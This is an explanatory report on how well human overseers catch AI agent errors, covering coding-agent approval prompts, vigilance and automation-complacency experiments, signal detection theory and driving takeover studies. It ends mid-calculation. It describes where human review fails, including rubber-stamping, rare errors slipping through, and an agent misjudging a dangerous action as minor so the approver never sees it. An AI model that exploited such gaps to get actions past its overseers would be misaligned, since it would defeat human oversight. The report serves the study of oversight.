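# How reliably people catch AI errors when they monitor passively or approve in volume

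## What passive monitoring is and how error detection is measured

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person follows what the system does and steps in when something goes wrong. A software developer does this when working with Claude Code, an AI agent from Anthropic that writes programs and runs commands on the developer's computer. Under manual approval, Claude Code asks the developer before it runs a command or changes a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In August 2026 an automated check replaced these prompts as the default for new sessions on several subscription plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), but developers can still choose manual approval. Those who do can get hundreds of requests in a working day. Most are probably for safe, routine commands, and users approve 97% of requests, by Anthropic's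 count. A request to delete rows from a live database would look much like the others, and the command would run if the developer clicked "approve" again.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, as Gaube, Langer and colleagues note in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for designing such oversight. The problem of how to divide work between people and machines is older than the law. Engineers have ranked ways of doing it since the 1970s, when Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) links that scale to present-day AI agents.

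### Watching, responding and approving

The developer's job is sign-off, in which a person records approval of an AI output or action before it takes effect. In passive monitoring, the system does the work itself, and the supervisor has to act only if it makes an error or raises an alarm. Watching for errors that trigger no alarm is a different job from responding to alarms.

In passive monitoring, a person watches a system that carries on unless they intervene, so they have to notice errors at the right moment. Gaube and colleagues describe people as poorly suited to long stretches of this work because they struggle to sustain vigilance. Psychologists have named two of the ways monitoring fails. The vigilance decrement is a fall in detection or a slowing of response as time on the task goes on. Automation complacency is checking a reliable system less than its remaining errors warrant.

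A person who responds to alarms doesn't have to decide when to look, but does have to work out what is happening and act before time runs out. Gaube and colleagues call this handover and separate it from error detection because it depends on situation awareness, which means perceiving what is going on, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. Someone who has spent the past hour on other work may hear the alarm and still have very little situation awareness.

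A person approving items one by one must find unannounced faults, as someone monitoring passively must. Approval requests and alarms both call for a response, but an alarm sounds because a device has registered a problem. Under manual approval in Claude Code, a permission prompt appears for safe and dangerous commands alike, so the approver learns almost nothing from its appearance about whether the command is a bad one. In high-volume review, the approver also has only seconds or a few minutes for each item. Unlike in passive monitoring, however, the action waits for the person's decision, so doing nothing is safe, at least until the queue builds up.

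*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts AI agents by the user's role, and two of its five roles bear on this distinction. An "observer" can only read the agent's activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. The agent consults an "approver" only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve alone, such as a missing password or a consequential action that needs sign-off. The approver role is a hybrid, because the agent filters some actions before it asks. The paper lists two open problems with this role: disengaged users may rubber-stamp whatever they see, and the agent may not reliably identify which actions are consequential. The approver never sees an error in an action that the agent misjudged as minor.

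People move between approving actions and monitoring passively. Claude Code users can let a whole session run without approval prompts, and The Decoder reports that they do so more often as they gain experience. The amount of work reviewed at once also varies. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes a mode in which the user reviews the agent's whole plan up front instead of each action in turn. Detection rates for plans and for single commands measure different things, even for the same person.

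### The driving equivalents: Level 2 and Level 3

The clearest published definitions of watching and responding come from driving. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, 0 to 5, in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

At Level 2, partial driving automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises throughout. In the plain-language chart published with its standard, SAE International (2021) tells Level 2 drivers, "You must constantly supervise these support features". At Level 3, conditional driving automation, the car drives itself within set limits, and the instruction is "When the feature requests, you must drive". The driver's job is therefore to watch at Level 2 and to respond at Level 3. One of the people behind the standard told SAE's magazine, Autonomous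 Vehicle Engineering (2021), that they had meant to draw "a very bright line" between the two levels, with no such thing as a "Level 2-Plus".

The 2018 edition of the taxonomy explains in more detail what the line means for the user. A Level 3 user need only be "receptive", which the taxonomy distinguishes from monitoring. For example, a person can become aware of a ringing fire alarm without having monitored it. A driver using adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature that keeps the distance to the car ahead, must instead monitor both the road and the feature, without waiting for an alert.

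Two examples in the same edition show the limits of receptivity. If a tie rod in the steering breaks, the car pulls hard to one side, and the Level 3 user should feel it and take over even without a request. If the glass drops out of a side mirror on an open highway, the drafters do not expect the user to notice. At Level 3 the automated system also monitors its own performance, so if it misreads the road, does not detect its mistake and causes no jolt that the user could feel, no person is responsible under the standard for catching the error.

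A Level 3 driving system issues a takeover request when the driver must resume control, and it can keep driving for at least several seconds afterward. Whether that is long enough depends on the takeover time, which runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking input.

SAE's definitions describe what the design expects of people, as the 2021 edition makes explicit. A driver who neglects to monitor the road still has the role of driver. Similarly, a reviewer who has stopped reading the prompts is still responsible for approving them.

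### The basic measures

Judging how well a watcher or an approver performs takes several measures. Error prevalence is the share of all items that contain an error. The detection rate is the share of errors that the reviewer catches. The false alarm rate is the share of correct items that the reviewer rejects. Each measure divides by a different total, and most confusion about oversight statistics comes from mixing up these totals.

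An escaped error is one that passes review and takes effect. A silent error is one that triggers no alarm, failed test or other visible sign. An error can be both, but a careful reader can catch a silent error in a draft contract, and a developer can let an error escape despite a failed test on the screen.

Published studies define terms such as "hit" and "false alarm" differently. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), in which language models replaced the human overseer, counts a "hit" when the overseer rejects an error. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts a "hit" when a person accepts correct AI advice and a "false alarm" when the person accepts wrong advice. A false alarm in the second sense is close to a miss in other studies, so anyone comparing figures has to check how each study defines its terms.

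### A worked example

Suppose a reviewer goes through 1,000 AI actions, of which 20 contain errors. The reviewer rejects 30 actions, and 8 of those contain errors.

| | Contains an error | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 8 | 22 | 30 |
| Approved | 12 | 958 | 970 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Of the 1,000 items, 20 contained errors, a prevalence of 2%. The reviewer approved 970 items, an approval rate of 97%. The reviewer made the right decision on 8 errors and 958 correct items, so overall accuracy was 96.6%. The reviewer wrongly flagged 22 of the 980 correct items, a false alarm rate of 2.2%, and caught 8 of the 20 errors and missed 12, a detection rate of 40%.

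The approval rate shows how many items a reviewer rejected, but not which ones. Here it would be 97% whether the 30 rejected items included all 20 errors or none of them. A manager who saw only the first line of a dashboard, with 97% approved and 96.6% decided correctly, might well conclude that review was working without knowing how many errors the reviewer had caught.

At a prevalence of 2%, accuracy depends only slightly on the detection rate. It equals 0.98 times the share of correct items approved plus 0.02 times the detection rate, so raising detection from zero to 100% adds only two percentage points. A person who approved all 1,000 items without reading any would catch no errors but score 98%, higher than the careful reviewer in the example. The reviewer scores lower because accuracy counts every item equally, so 22 needless rejections outweigh 8 caught errors. Equal weighting makes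 no sense if a needless rejection wastes a minute and a missed error destroys a database.

Someone who rejected 30 items at random would catch 0.6 errors on average, so this reviewer's 8 catches are not luck. The reviewer can tell bad items from good ones quite well but still lets most of the bad ones through.

Signal detection theory distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell errors from correct items, from the criterion, or response bias, which is how much suspicion the person needs before rejecting an item. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) gives the human and the machine separate sensitivities and criteria.

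The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ (read "d-prime"). It is calculated by converting the detection rate and the false alarm rate into positions on a standard normal curve and subtracting the second from the first. For the reviewer in the example, 40% sits at −0.25 and 2.2% at about −2.01, so d′ is about 1.75. Suppose the same reviewer becomes more suspicious and moves the threshold midway between the two kinds of item, while d′ stays the same. If the evidence is equally spread for both kinds, as the theory usually assumes, the detection rate rises to about 81%, or 16 of the 20 errors. The false alarm rate also rises, to about 19%, so the reviewer rejects roughly 187 correct actions instead of 22, which few workplaces would tolerate for long.

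A detection rate means little without a false alarm rate. *Beyond Accuracy* explains its measures using the example of a 99% hit rate and a 58% false alarm rate. An overseer with those rates would miss almost no errors but would also reject more than half of the good work. It also adds a separate count of rejections that identify the actual error, since a generally suspicious overseer will stop some errors by accident.

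The 40% detection rate is also imprecise because it is based on only 20 errors, even though the reviewer made a thousand decisions. By a standard calculation, the reviewer's long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 61%.

### What experiments and field records can show

In an experiment, researchers plant the errors themselves, so if they plant 20 and 12 get through, they know both numbers. Anthropic's comparison of manual and automatic approval includes a test of this kind. The company hired professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment set up for the test. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran either way.

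That design yields a true detection rate, but for a simplified job. The testers might have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects and had no database to lose, or more careful because they knew they were being evaluated, though not for what. It is hard to say which effect is larger. Researchers also have a strong practical reason to make errors more common than they are at work, since at a realistic error rate of 2%, a participant would have to read 50 items on average to meet one error. However, a person who finds an error in one of every five items has more reason to keep looking.

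Field records come from people doing their jobs under real deadlines and with real consequences, but they usually lack the left-hand column of the table. A log of the example would hold 970 approvals and 30 rejections, and anyone who rechecked the rejections would find the 8 errors. The other 12 errors would be unmarked among the approvals. An auditor who drew 100 approved items at random would expect to find about one of them, and would have roughly a 27% chance of finding none.

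Some organisations instead start with harm and look for the errors behind it. Anthropic also took real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had opted in to such use of their data, and had a model grade each one for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. This can reveal errors that a person approved, but only in flagged sessions, and silent errors are the least likely to be flagged. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, treats such after-the-fact auditing as separate from real-time monitoring, and as necessary but limited. Crash investigations of automated cars are similarly incomplete. Investigators can often establish what a driver failed to notice before a collision, but nobody keeps a full count of the faults that drivers noticed and corrected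 on uneventful trips, so crash files cannot provide a detection rate.

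## Laboratory experiments on monitoring reliable machines

Psychologists have studied since the 1940s why people miss errors when they watch equipment that seldom goes wrong. They have four main explanations: the person has been watching too long, trusts the machine too much, has no part in the work, or has stopped expecting errors because they are so rare. At work these conditions usually occur together, because people who supervise reliable machines have long shifts, little to do and few errors to catch, but experiments can vary them one at a time.

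### Time on task

During the Second World War, radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching their screens for the blips of German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, but the longer they watched, the more signals they missed, according to *Workload Transition*, a National Academies volume. The Royal Air Force asked for a study, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth devised the Clock Test, which he published in 1948. Participants watched a clock-like device whose pointer moved in single steps, and had to report an occasional double step. Over time they detected fewer double steps and took longer to report them, a decline known as the vigilance decrement. Mackworth found that shorter work periods, breaks and feedback all improved performance, and that amphetamines improved it temporarily.

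Mackworth's result applies most directly to passive monitoring and less directly to sign-off. A watcher who looks away during a double step misses it, while a permission prompt stays on the screen until the developer answers it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) draws the same distinction between vigilance experiments, where signals are brief, and medical screening, where the image stays up until the reader moves on.

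Researchers disagree about why attention fades. Some think watching is demanding work that uses up attention faster than the watcher can restore it, in which case the remedy would be to give the watcher less to do. Others think watching is so dull that the mind drifts, in which case the watcher would need more to do. Performance should suffer most on demanding tasks if the first explanation is right, and on easy tasks if the second is.

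In Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman's *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), people monitored for 30 minutes, on a simple task, a complex task, or a complex task combined with others, and a single failure occurred. On the simple task and the combination, more people caught the failure when it came in the first 10 minutes than in the last 10. On the complex task alone, they caught it equally well in both periods. Underload would explain the decline on the simple task and exhaustion the decline on the combination, so both accounts may be right about different jobs. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (2025), a commentary on the main theories, argues that people cannot sustain perfect attention, even in principle.

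Some of the decline may reflect a change in the observers' criterion, or threshold for reporting a signal, rather than a failure of attention. In the 1960s Baddeley and Colquhoun varied how often signals appeared in vigilance tasks, and Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that this affected only the criterion. A person who starts a shift expecting signals and sees hardly any may come to need stronger evidence before reporting one.

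### Reliability and complacency

When a system is usually right, the person supervising it has a reason to pay attention to other things. Researchers mostly study this with a simplified cockpit on a computer screen. In one version, described in MITRE's (2021) review of complacency research, participants manually perform a tracking task and manage the fuel supply, and must also notice when an automated system fails.

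In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh ran the experiment that established the effect. Some participants used automation with constant reliability, while others used automation whose reliability varied. After about 20 minutes, those with constant reliability were detecting substantially fewer failures than the others. When monitoring was the only task, however, people detected failures very efficiently whether reliability was constant or variable.

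The second result helps explain complacency. Participants could evidently recognise a failure when they looked for one, but they missed failures when other work competed for their attention and they had no recent reason to check the automation. Having only one task does not guarantee good monitoring, though, because Mackworth's participants had nothing else to do and their monitoring still got worse. How hard the signal is to see probably matters as well.

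Later studies had similar results. Singh, Tiwari and Singh gave 120 people who were not pilots either 30 or 60 minutes of training on a flight simulation and compared three reliability conditions. Complacency was greatest when reliability was high and constant. In 1993, May and colleagues also found that people caught a larger share of failures when the automation failed more often. Making a system more reliable therefore reduces the proportion of remaining errors that its supervisor catches, which its developer may not notice. The total number of missed errors can still fall. If a system's error rate drops from 10% to 1% while detection drops from 80% to 40%, missed errors fall from 20 per thousand items to 6.

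In most of these experiments the automation fails repeatedly within an hour or so, which would be a poor record for real equipment. Molloy and Parasuraman therefore used a single failure, and found that people still monitored inefficiently. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) ran two studies in which participants flew a simulated aircraft manually while monitoring several displays. They tested how well participants noticed display failures and whether they caught a single automation failure over three sessions. The more participants trusted the system, the less effectively they monitored it. People who monitor a highly reliable system rarely see it fail. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, concluded that complex tasks and long experience may severely impair monitoring of such a system.

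Single-failure experiments are realistic but imprecise. Because each participant sees only one failure, these experiments measure the share of people who catch it, not how often any one person would catch failures. If 15 out of 30 participants caught the failure, the true share could plausibly be between about a third and two thirds.

### The optimal-sampling objection

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, two researchers on human supervision of machines, objected that a supervisor can't be called complacent unless we know how much checking the machine's remaining errors warrant. A person who rarely looks at a reliable machine may be looking as often as they should.

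A simple calculation gives the objection some force. Suppose each check costs the supervisor 5 seconds of other work, and a failure does damage worth 10 seconds of work for every minute it goes unnoticed. Checking more often wastes more time, while checking less often leaves failures running for longer. If the supervisor checks every T minutes, a failure runs unnoticed for T/2 minutes on average, and the total cost is lowest when

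T = √(2 × cost of a check / (failure rate × damage per minute)).

The best interval between checks is about 8 minutes if the machine fails once an hour, and about 77 minutes if it fails once every hundred hours. A machine that is a hundred times more reliable should therefore be checked about a tenth as often. The ideal supervisor of the more reliable machine would take an average of 39 minutes to notice a failure. An experimenter who allowed five minutes for a response would record a miss more than nine times in ten, and might well call this supervisor complacent.

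The ideal monitoring rate depends on the task, however. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* sets out a cost function for how people divide their attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. In that model, unlike in the simple formula, the best strategy is the same at every level of reliability. Applied to earlier experimental data, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the others, which looks like complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should make it less efficient, so the paper concludes that the data do not fit the complacency explanation.

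By contrast, a study of 40 undergraduates described in MITRE's review suggests that these students' poor monitoring was more a result of general inattention than a sensible strategy. Those who scored high on a complacency questionnaire did worse at monitoring the automated system over two 40-minute sessions. They also did worse at the tracking task, which they performed manually, though their tracking should have improved if they had neglected the automation to concentrate on it. High scorers also tended to be more prone to boredom (a correlation of 0.60) and to everyday lapses of attention (0.71).

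The objection is a good reason not to blame the supervisor, but it doesn't help anyone who relies on the supervisor to catch failures. A failure that goes unnoticed for 39 minutes does the same damage whether the supervisor is rational or lazy. The calculation also assumes that the supervisor knows the failure rate and suffers the consequences of a miss. An employee with a quota to meet may know little about the failure rate and be little affected by a miss.

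In experiments with banks of dials, participants' chance of looking at a dial depended on its pointer's angle and speed rather than on a fixed timetable. This works well when a gauge drifts toward a limit, but an error without warning signs attracts no extra looks.

### Loss of involvement

People may also monitor badly because they are no longer doing the work. A pilot flying by hand feels how the aircraft responds and sees the results of each correction, but one who only watches has to work this out from the display. Researchers describe the person who only watches as "out of the loop".

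Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" is the best-known statement of the problem. According to the essay *Attention-Boosting Protocols*, Bainbridge drew on vigilance research suggesting that people can keep up visual monitoring for only about half an hour. After that, she wrote, it is "impossible even for a highly motivated human being". If she is right, choosing conscientious supervisors or telling them to concentrate would not solve the problem.

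The experiments give some support to the idea that people catch failures better when they are involved in the task. May and colleagues varied the automation's reliability and also compared monitoring with manual performance. People detected failures less well when monitoring than when performing the task manually, even when the automation was quite unreliable and gave them plenty of reason to check it.

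In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested two forms of adaptive allocation, in which control of a task moves between person and machine during the session. One form followed a model, and the other responded to how well the person was performing. Both improved monitoring, possibly because they kept the person involved. But a period of manual control also gives the person a break from monitoring and a reminder of what the instruments look like when something is wrong, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

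The 1993 experiment is hard to reconcile with the idea that people miss failures only because they are uninvolved. Participants who monitored and did no manual work detected failures very well. Lack of involvement may matter more after detection, when the person has to understand the failure and respond to it. An experiment in which people only report faults would hardly measure that effect.

### Rare errors

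Even a rested, suspicious and attentive supervisor can miss errors because they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, showed this in a task modelled on baggage screening. People looked for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures of objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They also raised fewer false alarms when tools were rare.

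Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the basic result in 2007 with 20 young adults and displays of 3 to 18 blurred objects. Participants could search each display for as long as they liked, and were told to treat the task like airport security and resist automatic "no" responses. The half who could not correct their answers missed 10% of the tools when 50% of the displays contained one, 19% when 10% did, and 31% when 2% did. Their false alarm rate fell from 0.70% to 0.22% to 0.06%.

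Misses and false alarms moved in opposite directions. If rarity had only made people careless or tired, both should have increased. A short calculation from signal detection theory can explain the pattern.

### Why the best threshold rises when errors are rare

Suppose a reviewer forms an impression of how suspicious each item is. Impressions of correct items follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Impressions of errors follow a curve with the same spread but a higher mean, d′. The curves overlap, so some correct items look more suspicious than some errors. The reviewer rejects every item whose suspiciousness is above a threshold and approves the rest.

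To place the threshold, compare the expected costs for a single item. Approving it does harm only if it is an error, and rejecting it does harm only if it is correct. The reviewer should therefore reject the item when

probability that it is an error × cost of a miss > probability that it is correct × cost of a false alarm.

Both probabilities depend on the impression and on how common errors were to begin with. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the item is an error equal p / (1 − p), where p is the error prevalence, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more probable the impression would be from an error than from a correct item. Rearranging gives the rule: reject when the likelihood ratio is greater than

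β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

With two bell curves of equal spread, the threshold lies at d′/2 + ln β / d′ on the scale of suspicion. The detection rate is the share of the error curve above that threshold, Φ(d′/2 − ln β / d′), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The results below are for a reviewer with a d′ of 2, who is fairly good at telling errors from correct items.

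| Error prevalence | Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | β | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 1 | 9 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 1 | 99 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 20 | 4.95 | 58% | 3.6% |
| 1% | 99 | 1 | 84% | 16% |

If missing an error and rejecting a correct item are equally bad, then at a prevalence of 1% a reviewer should reject an item only when it looks at least 99 times more like an error than like a correct item. Few errors meet that threshold, so a reviewer who follows this rule misses 90% of them. If a miss is instead 20 times as bad as a false rejection, the detection rate goes back up to 58%. In a batch of 10,000 items with 100 errors, this reviewer would catch 58 errors instead of 10, but would also reject about 356 correct items instead of 5.

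The reviewer's ability is the same in every row, because d′ stays at 2, and only the amount of suspicion needed for a rejection changes. If errors became common again and the reviewer came to expect them, detection would return to 84% without any training. To catch more errors without more false alarms, the reviewer would need training that made errors easier to recognise.

Fleck and Mitroff's figures fit this well. d′, calculated from the average rates of the participants who could not correct their answers, is about 3.7 at all three levels of prevalence. With that sensitivity, and if misses and false alarms counted equally, the best possible detection rate would fall from 97% at a prevalence of 50% to 80% at 2%. The participants' detection rate fell from 90% to 69%. They were already more reluctant to say "yes" at 50% prevalence than the theory recommends, and their reluctance grew by roughly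 the amount it predicts as targets became rarer. The agreement should be treated with caution, because at a false alarm rate of 0.06% the average participant made fewer than one false alarm in the whole low-prevalence block.

Caruso and colleagues tested the pattern across 29 publications, with 62 comparisons between low prevalence (1% to 30%) and medium prevalence (40% to 60%). At low prevalence, the criterion shifted by 1.80 standard deviations (Hedges' g) toward answering "nothing there", a very large effect. Sensitivity differed by only 0.13, which could easily be chance. Shifts were larger in smaller studies, a possible sign of publication bias, and Caruso and colleagues could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. The size of the shift is therefore less certain than its direction, which is hard to doubt.

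People respond more to how rare a target is than to the consequences of missing it. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that unequal rewards helped participants find rare targets faster and more accurately, but prevalence had the stronger effect when the two conflicted. Telling a reviewer that a missed error would be a disaster will therefore probably move the threshold less than it should under the formula.

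### What lies behind the shift

A higher threshold describes how people's answers change without explaining why. Fleck and Mitroff thought that many misses happened because people who had answered "no" hundreds of times saw the tool only after pressing the "no" key again. They let the other half of their participants press a key to reverse the previous answer. Before corrections, this group missed 8%, 19% and 27% of the tools as prevalence fell, much like the first group. After corrections, they missed 4%, 10% and 10%, and the effect of prevalence was no longer statistically significant.

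This suggests that letting people undo an approval could catch many errors with little extra effort. But in later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, the chance to correct an answer did not eliminate the prevalence effect. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* notes that correction helped only marginally when the task was difficult. People can correct a hasty answer only if they notice the error, and in a hard task they often don't.

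Wolfe calls the criterion shift an important part of the effect, but not all of it. People may also give up searching sooner. In Fleck and Mitroff's data, responses before a miss were on average 231 milliseconds faster than those before a successful detection. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews eye-tracking studies of baggage screening, which found that searchers looked at fewer objects per image as targets became rarer. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable average fall in sensitivity, although a reviewer who stops reading early has less evidence and would be expected to show one. Their estimate does not rule out a fall in particular tasks.

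Early quitting can't fully explain why people miss rare errors, because they miss a rare kind more often even when other kinds are common. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, participants looked for two kinds of target that appeared at different rates. They missed the rarer kind more often and responded more slowly when they did find it. Fatigue, slips of the hand and giving up early should have affected both kinds.

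The mobile game Airport Scanner provided a much larger test, with millions of searches. Players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They found those 30 only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A reviewer may be in a similar position when an AI system often makes small formatting errors and deletes the wrong file once in a thousand items. The common errors would keep the reviewer active but not alert to the serious one.

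Caruso and colleagues found that the threshold rose more when participants got feedback after every trial on whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that nothing was there. Song and Wolfe found that rarity affected the detection of road hazards only when they gave feedback. Most reviewers at work never learn which of their approvals were mistakes, so experiments with constant feedback may overstate the problem for them. But Fleck and Mitroff found the effect without giving feedback, perhaps because they announced the prevalence before each set of trials.

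### Students, artificial displays and skilled work

Most participants in these experiments were students or other volunteers without professional experience. Wolfe explains that professionals are hard to recruit because experiments with rare targets take thousands of trials. A radiologist might read that many cases in a year but not in an afternoon, and course credit wouldn't persuade one to take part.

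In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service, with the radiologists' consent. They spread the cases over nine months to keep cancer rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session, according to Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*. False alarms were somewhat lower in the clinic, as with the students. A special reading session differs from a working day in more than the number of cancers, so the comparison is imperfect. Wolfe also reports similar effects in specialists who read cervical screening tests and in newly trained airport screeners.

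Other results with medical images are less clear. In a laboratory study by Gur and colleagues in 2003, prevalence had no significant effect on how accurately readers detected disease. Fleck and Mitroff suggest that pace could explain why their own results differed, since readers of X-rays typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image while their participants took under three seconds. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses at low prevalence, even among novices, and suggests the task may have been too easy. If pace is the reason, high-volume review resembles the student experiments more than careful radiology does.

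Skill helps, but signal detection theory predicts that even skilled reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. A reviewer with a d′ of 3 who gives misses and false alarms equal weight would catch 93% of errors at a prevalence of 50% and 49% at a prevalence of 1%. At 1%, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 would catch 10%. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals in the size of the shift. The student experiments are therefore a better guide to the direction in which professionals' performance will move than to their detection rates. Even the 30% miss rate among radiologists does not measure the hospital's performance, because the researchers had picked fairly subtle cancers.

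Expertise helps least with kinds of error that the expert isn't looking for. Wolfe and two colleagues placed a picture of a gorilla in a stack of chest scans and asked 24 radiologists to search for lung nodules, and only four reported the gorilla.

Artificial displays also leave out the need for context. Anyone who looks long enough at a jumble of objects will recognise a tool in it, but a reviewer can judge whether a command to delete a folder is an error only by knowing what the folder contains and what the developer wanted. In such work, d′ depends on what the reviewer knows about the task and has time to find out, which experiments with simple visual targets hold constant almost by design.

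## Driving experiments on takeover time and situation awareness

A driver who takes over from an automated car has to work out what is happening while the car keeps moving. At 130 km/h, it travels 36 metres a second. Researchers have timed this handover in well over a hundred experiments, nearly all in simulators. They know fairly precisely how soon drivers touch the controls after an alert, but less about what drivers understand at that moment, and even less about faults that trigger no alert.

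### The steps of a takeover

Suppose a Level 3 car is driving itself along a motorway while the driver reads a message on a phone. There are roadworks ahead that the car can't handle, which is called a system limit, so it sounds a takeover request. The driver looks up at the road, puts the phone down, moves both hands to the wheel and a foot to the pedals, and decides whether to brake or change lanes. The driver then makes the first deliberate input by turning the wheel or pressing the brake. The car may still weave for some seconds before the driver has it under stable control. The time budget runs from the takeover request until the driver must be in control, which in this case is when the car reaches the roadworks.

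Researchers use different endpoints when they measure takeover time. The international standard ISO 21959:2020 defines it as the time from the takeover request to the start of manual driving. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, found that some researchers count manual driving as starting when the driver's hands are on the wheel or the driver presses a button. Others wait for the first deliberate input, usually more than 2 degrees of steering or more than 10% of brake travel. A driver who grips the wheel after 1.5 seconds and starts to steer after 2.5 seconds would have a takeover time of 1.5 seconds under the first definition and 2.5 seconds under the second. Liang and colleagues chose the later point, partly because the time drivers take to get their hands ready varies little between situations.

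Researchers can also measure takeover time from different starting points. When there is a takeover request, they measure from the request. Without one, they have to decide when the driver could first have known about the problem. Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021), in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*, reviewed 36 simulator studies. For drives without a request, they measure from the moment a danger becomes visible in the simulated scene. Drivers don't always notice a danger immediately, so these times include any time they spent looking elsewhere.

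### What makes takeovers faster or slower

The best source of average takeover times is *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It includes 520 averages, one for each group or condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 98 metres in that time.

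These figures don't measure how fast people can react. The longest average was about 20 seconds, in an experiment where a 60-second countdown let drivers take their time. Zhang and colleagues distinguish drivers' ability to act quickly from their motivation to do so. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seating position before they take over.

Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same study to isolate the effect of each factor. Drivers took 1.35 seconds longer on average to take over when the time budget was long than when it was short, and 1.33 seconds longer when they were holding a device. They were a second faster at their second takeover than at their first. For drivers with free hands, a visual task such as reading added only 0.29 seconds. Drivers responded about 1.4 seconds sooner to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual request,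 but that figure comes from five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect.

The meta-analysis also includes a statistical model that estimates the effect of changing one condition at a time. In the baseline case, a Level 3 driver is doing a visual task that leaves the hands free when an audible request to take over comes. The situation is urgent, which usually means a collision is at most 8 seconds away, and the driver doesn't have to allow for other road users.

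| Condition | Estimated mean takeover time | Distance travelled at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 s | 78 m |
| Level 2 instead of Level 3 | 1.62 s | 59 m |
| Request also vibrates | 1.80 s | 65 m |
| No visual task | 1.95 s | 70 m |
| Other road users to allow for | 2.58 s | 93 m |
| No sound in the request | 2.66 s | 96 m |
| Device in the driver's hands | 2.71 s | 98 m |
| Medium urgency | 2.75 s | 99 m |
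| Low urgency | 3.43 s | 124 m |

Drivers take longer to regain control when they are holding a phone than when they are reading from a fixed screen, probably because moving their arms back to the wheel takes time. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend that drivers not use handheld devices where an urgent takeover is possible.

In studies that compared driving with and without a takeover request, drivers took over 0.58 seconds faster when they got one. Simple averages across all studies misleadingly show the opposite, with 2.75 seconds for drivers who got a request and 2.40 seconds for those who didn't. The experiments without requests mostly put people in Level 2 cars, where they were already supposed to be watching the road.

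A later meta-analysis of 51 studies found that takeover times were about 65% shorter with takeover requests and about 15% shorter with head-up displays, which project information into the driver's view of the road. It also linked heavier traffic to faster takeovers, which conflicts with the results of Zhang and colleagues. Faster takeovers were associated with harsher acceleration, more variable lane position and moderately more crashes. This is probably because emergencies call for both quick reactions and violent manoeuvres, not because reacting quickly causes crashes. A short takeover time can therefore be a sign that the driver was in trouble.

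### How much time drivers need

Takeover times are right-skewed, as Liang and colleagues report: most drivers respond fairly soon, and a few take much longer. A rough calculation shows why this makes the mean a poor basis for a time budget. In studies that gave both figures, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was 1.123 times the median. If individual times follow a log-normal curve, a common shape for skewed response times, this ratio determines their spread:

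σ = √(2 × ln 1.123) ≈ 0.48,

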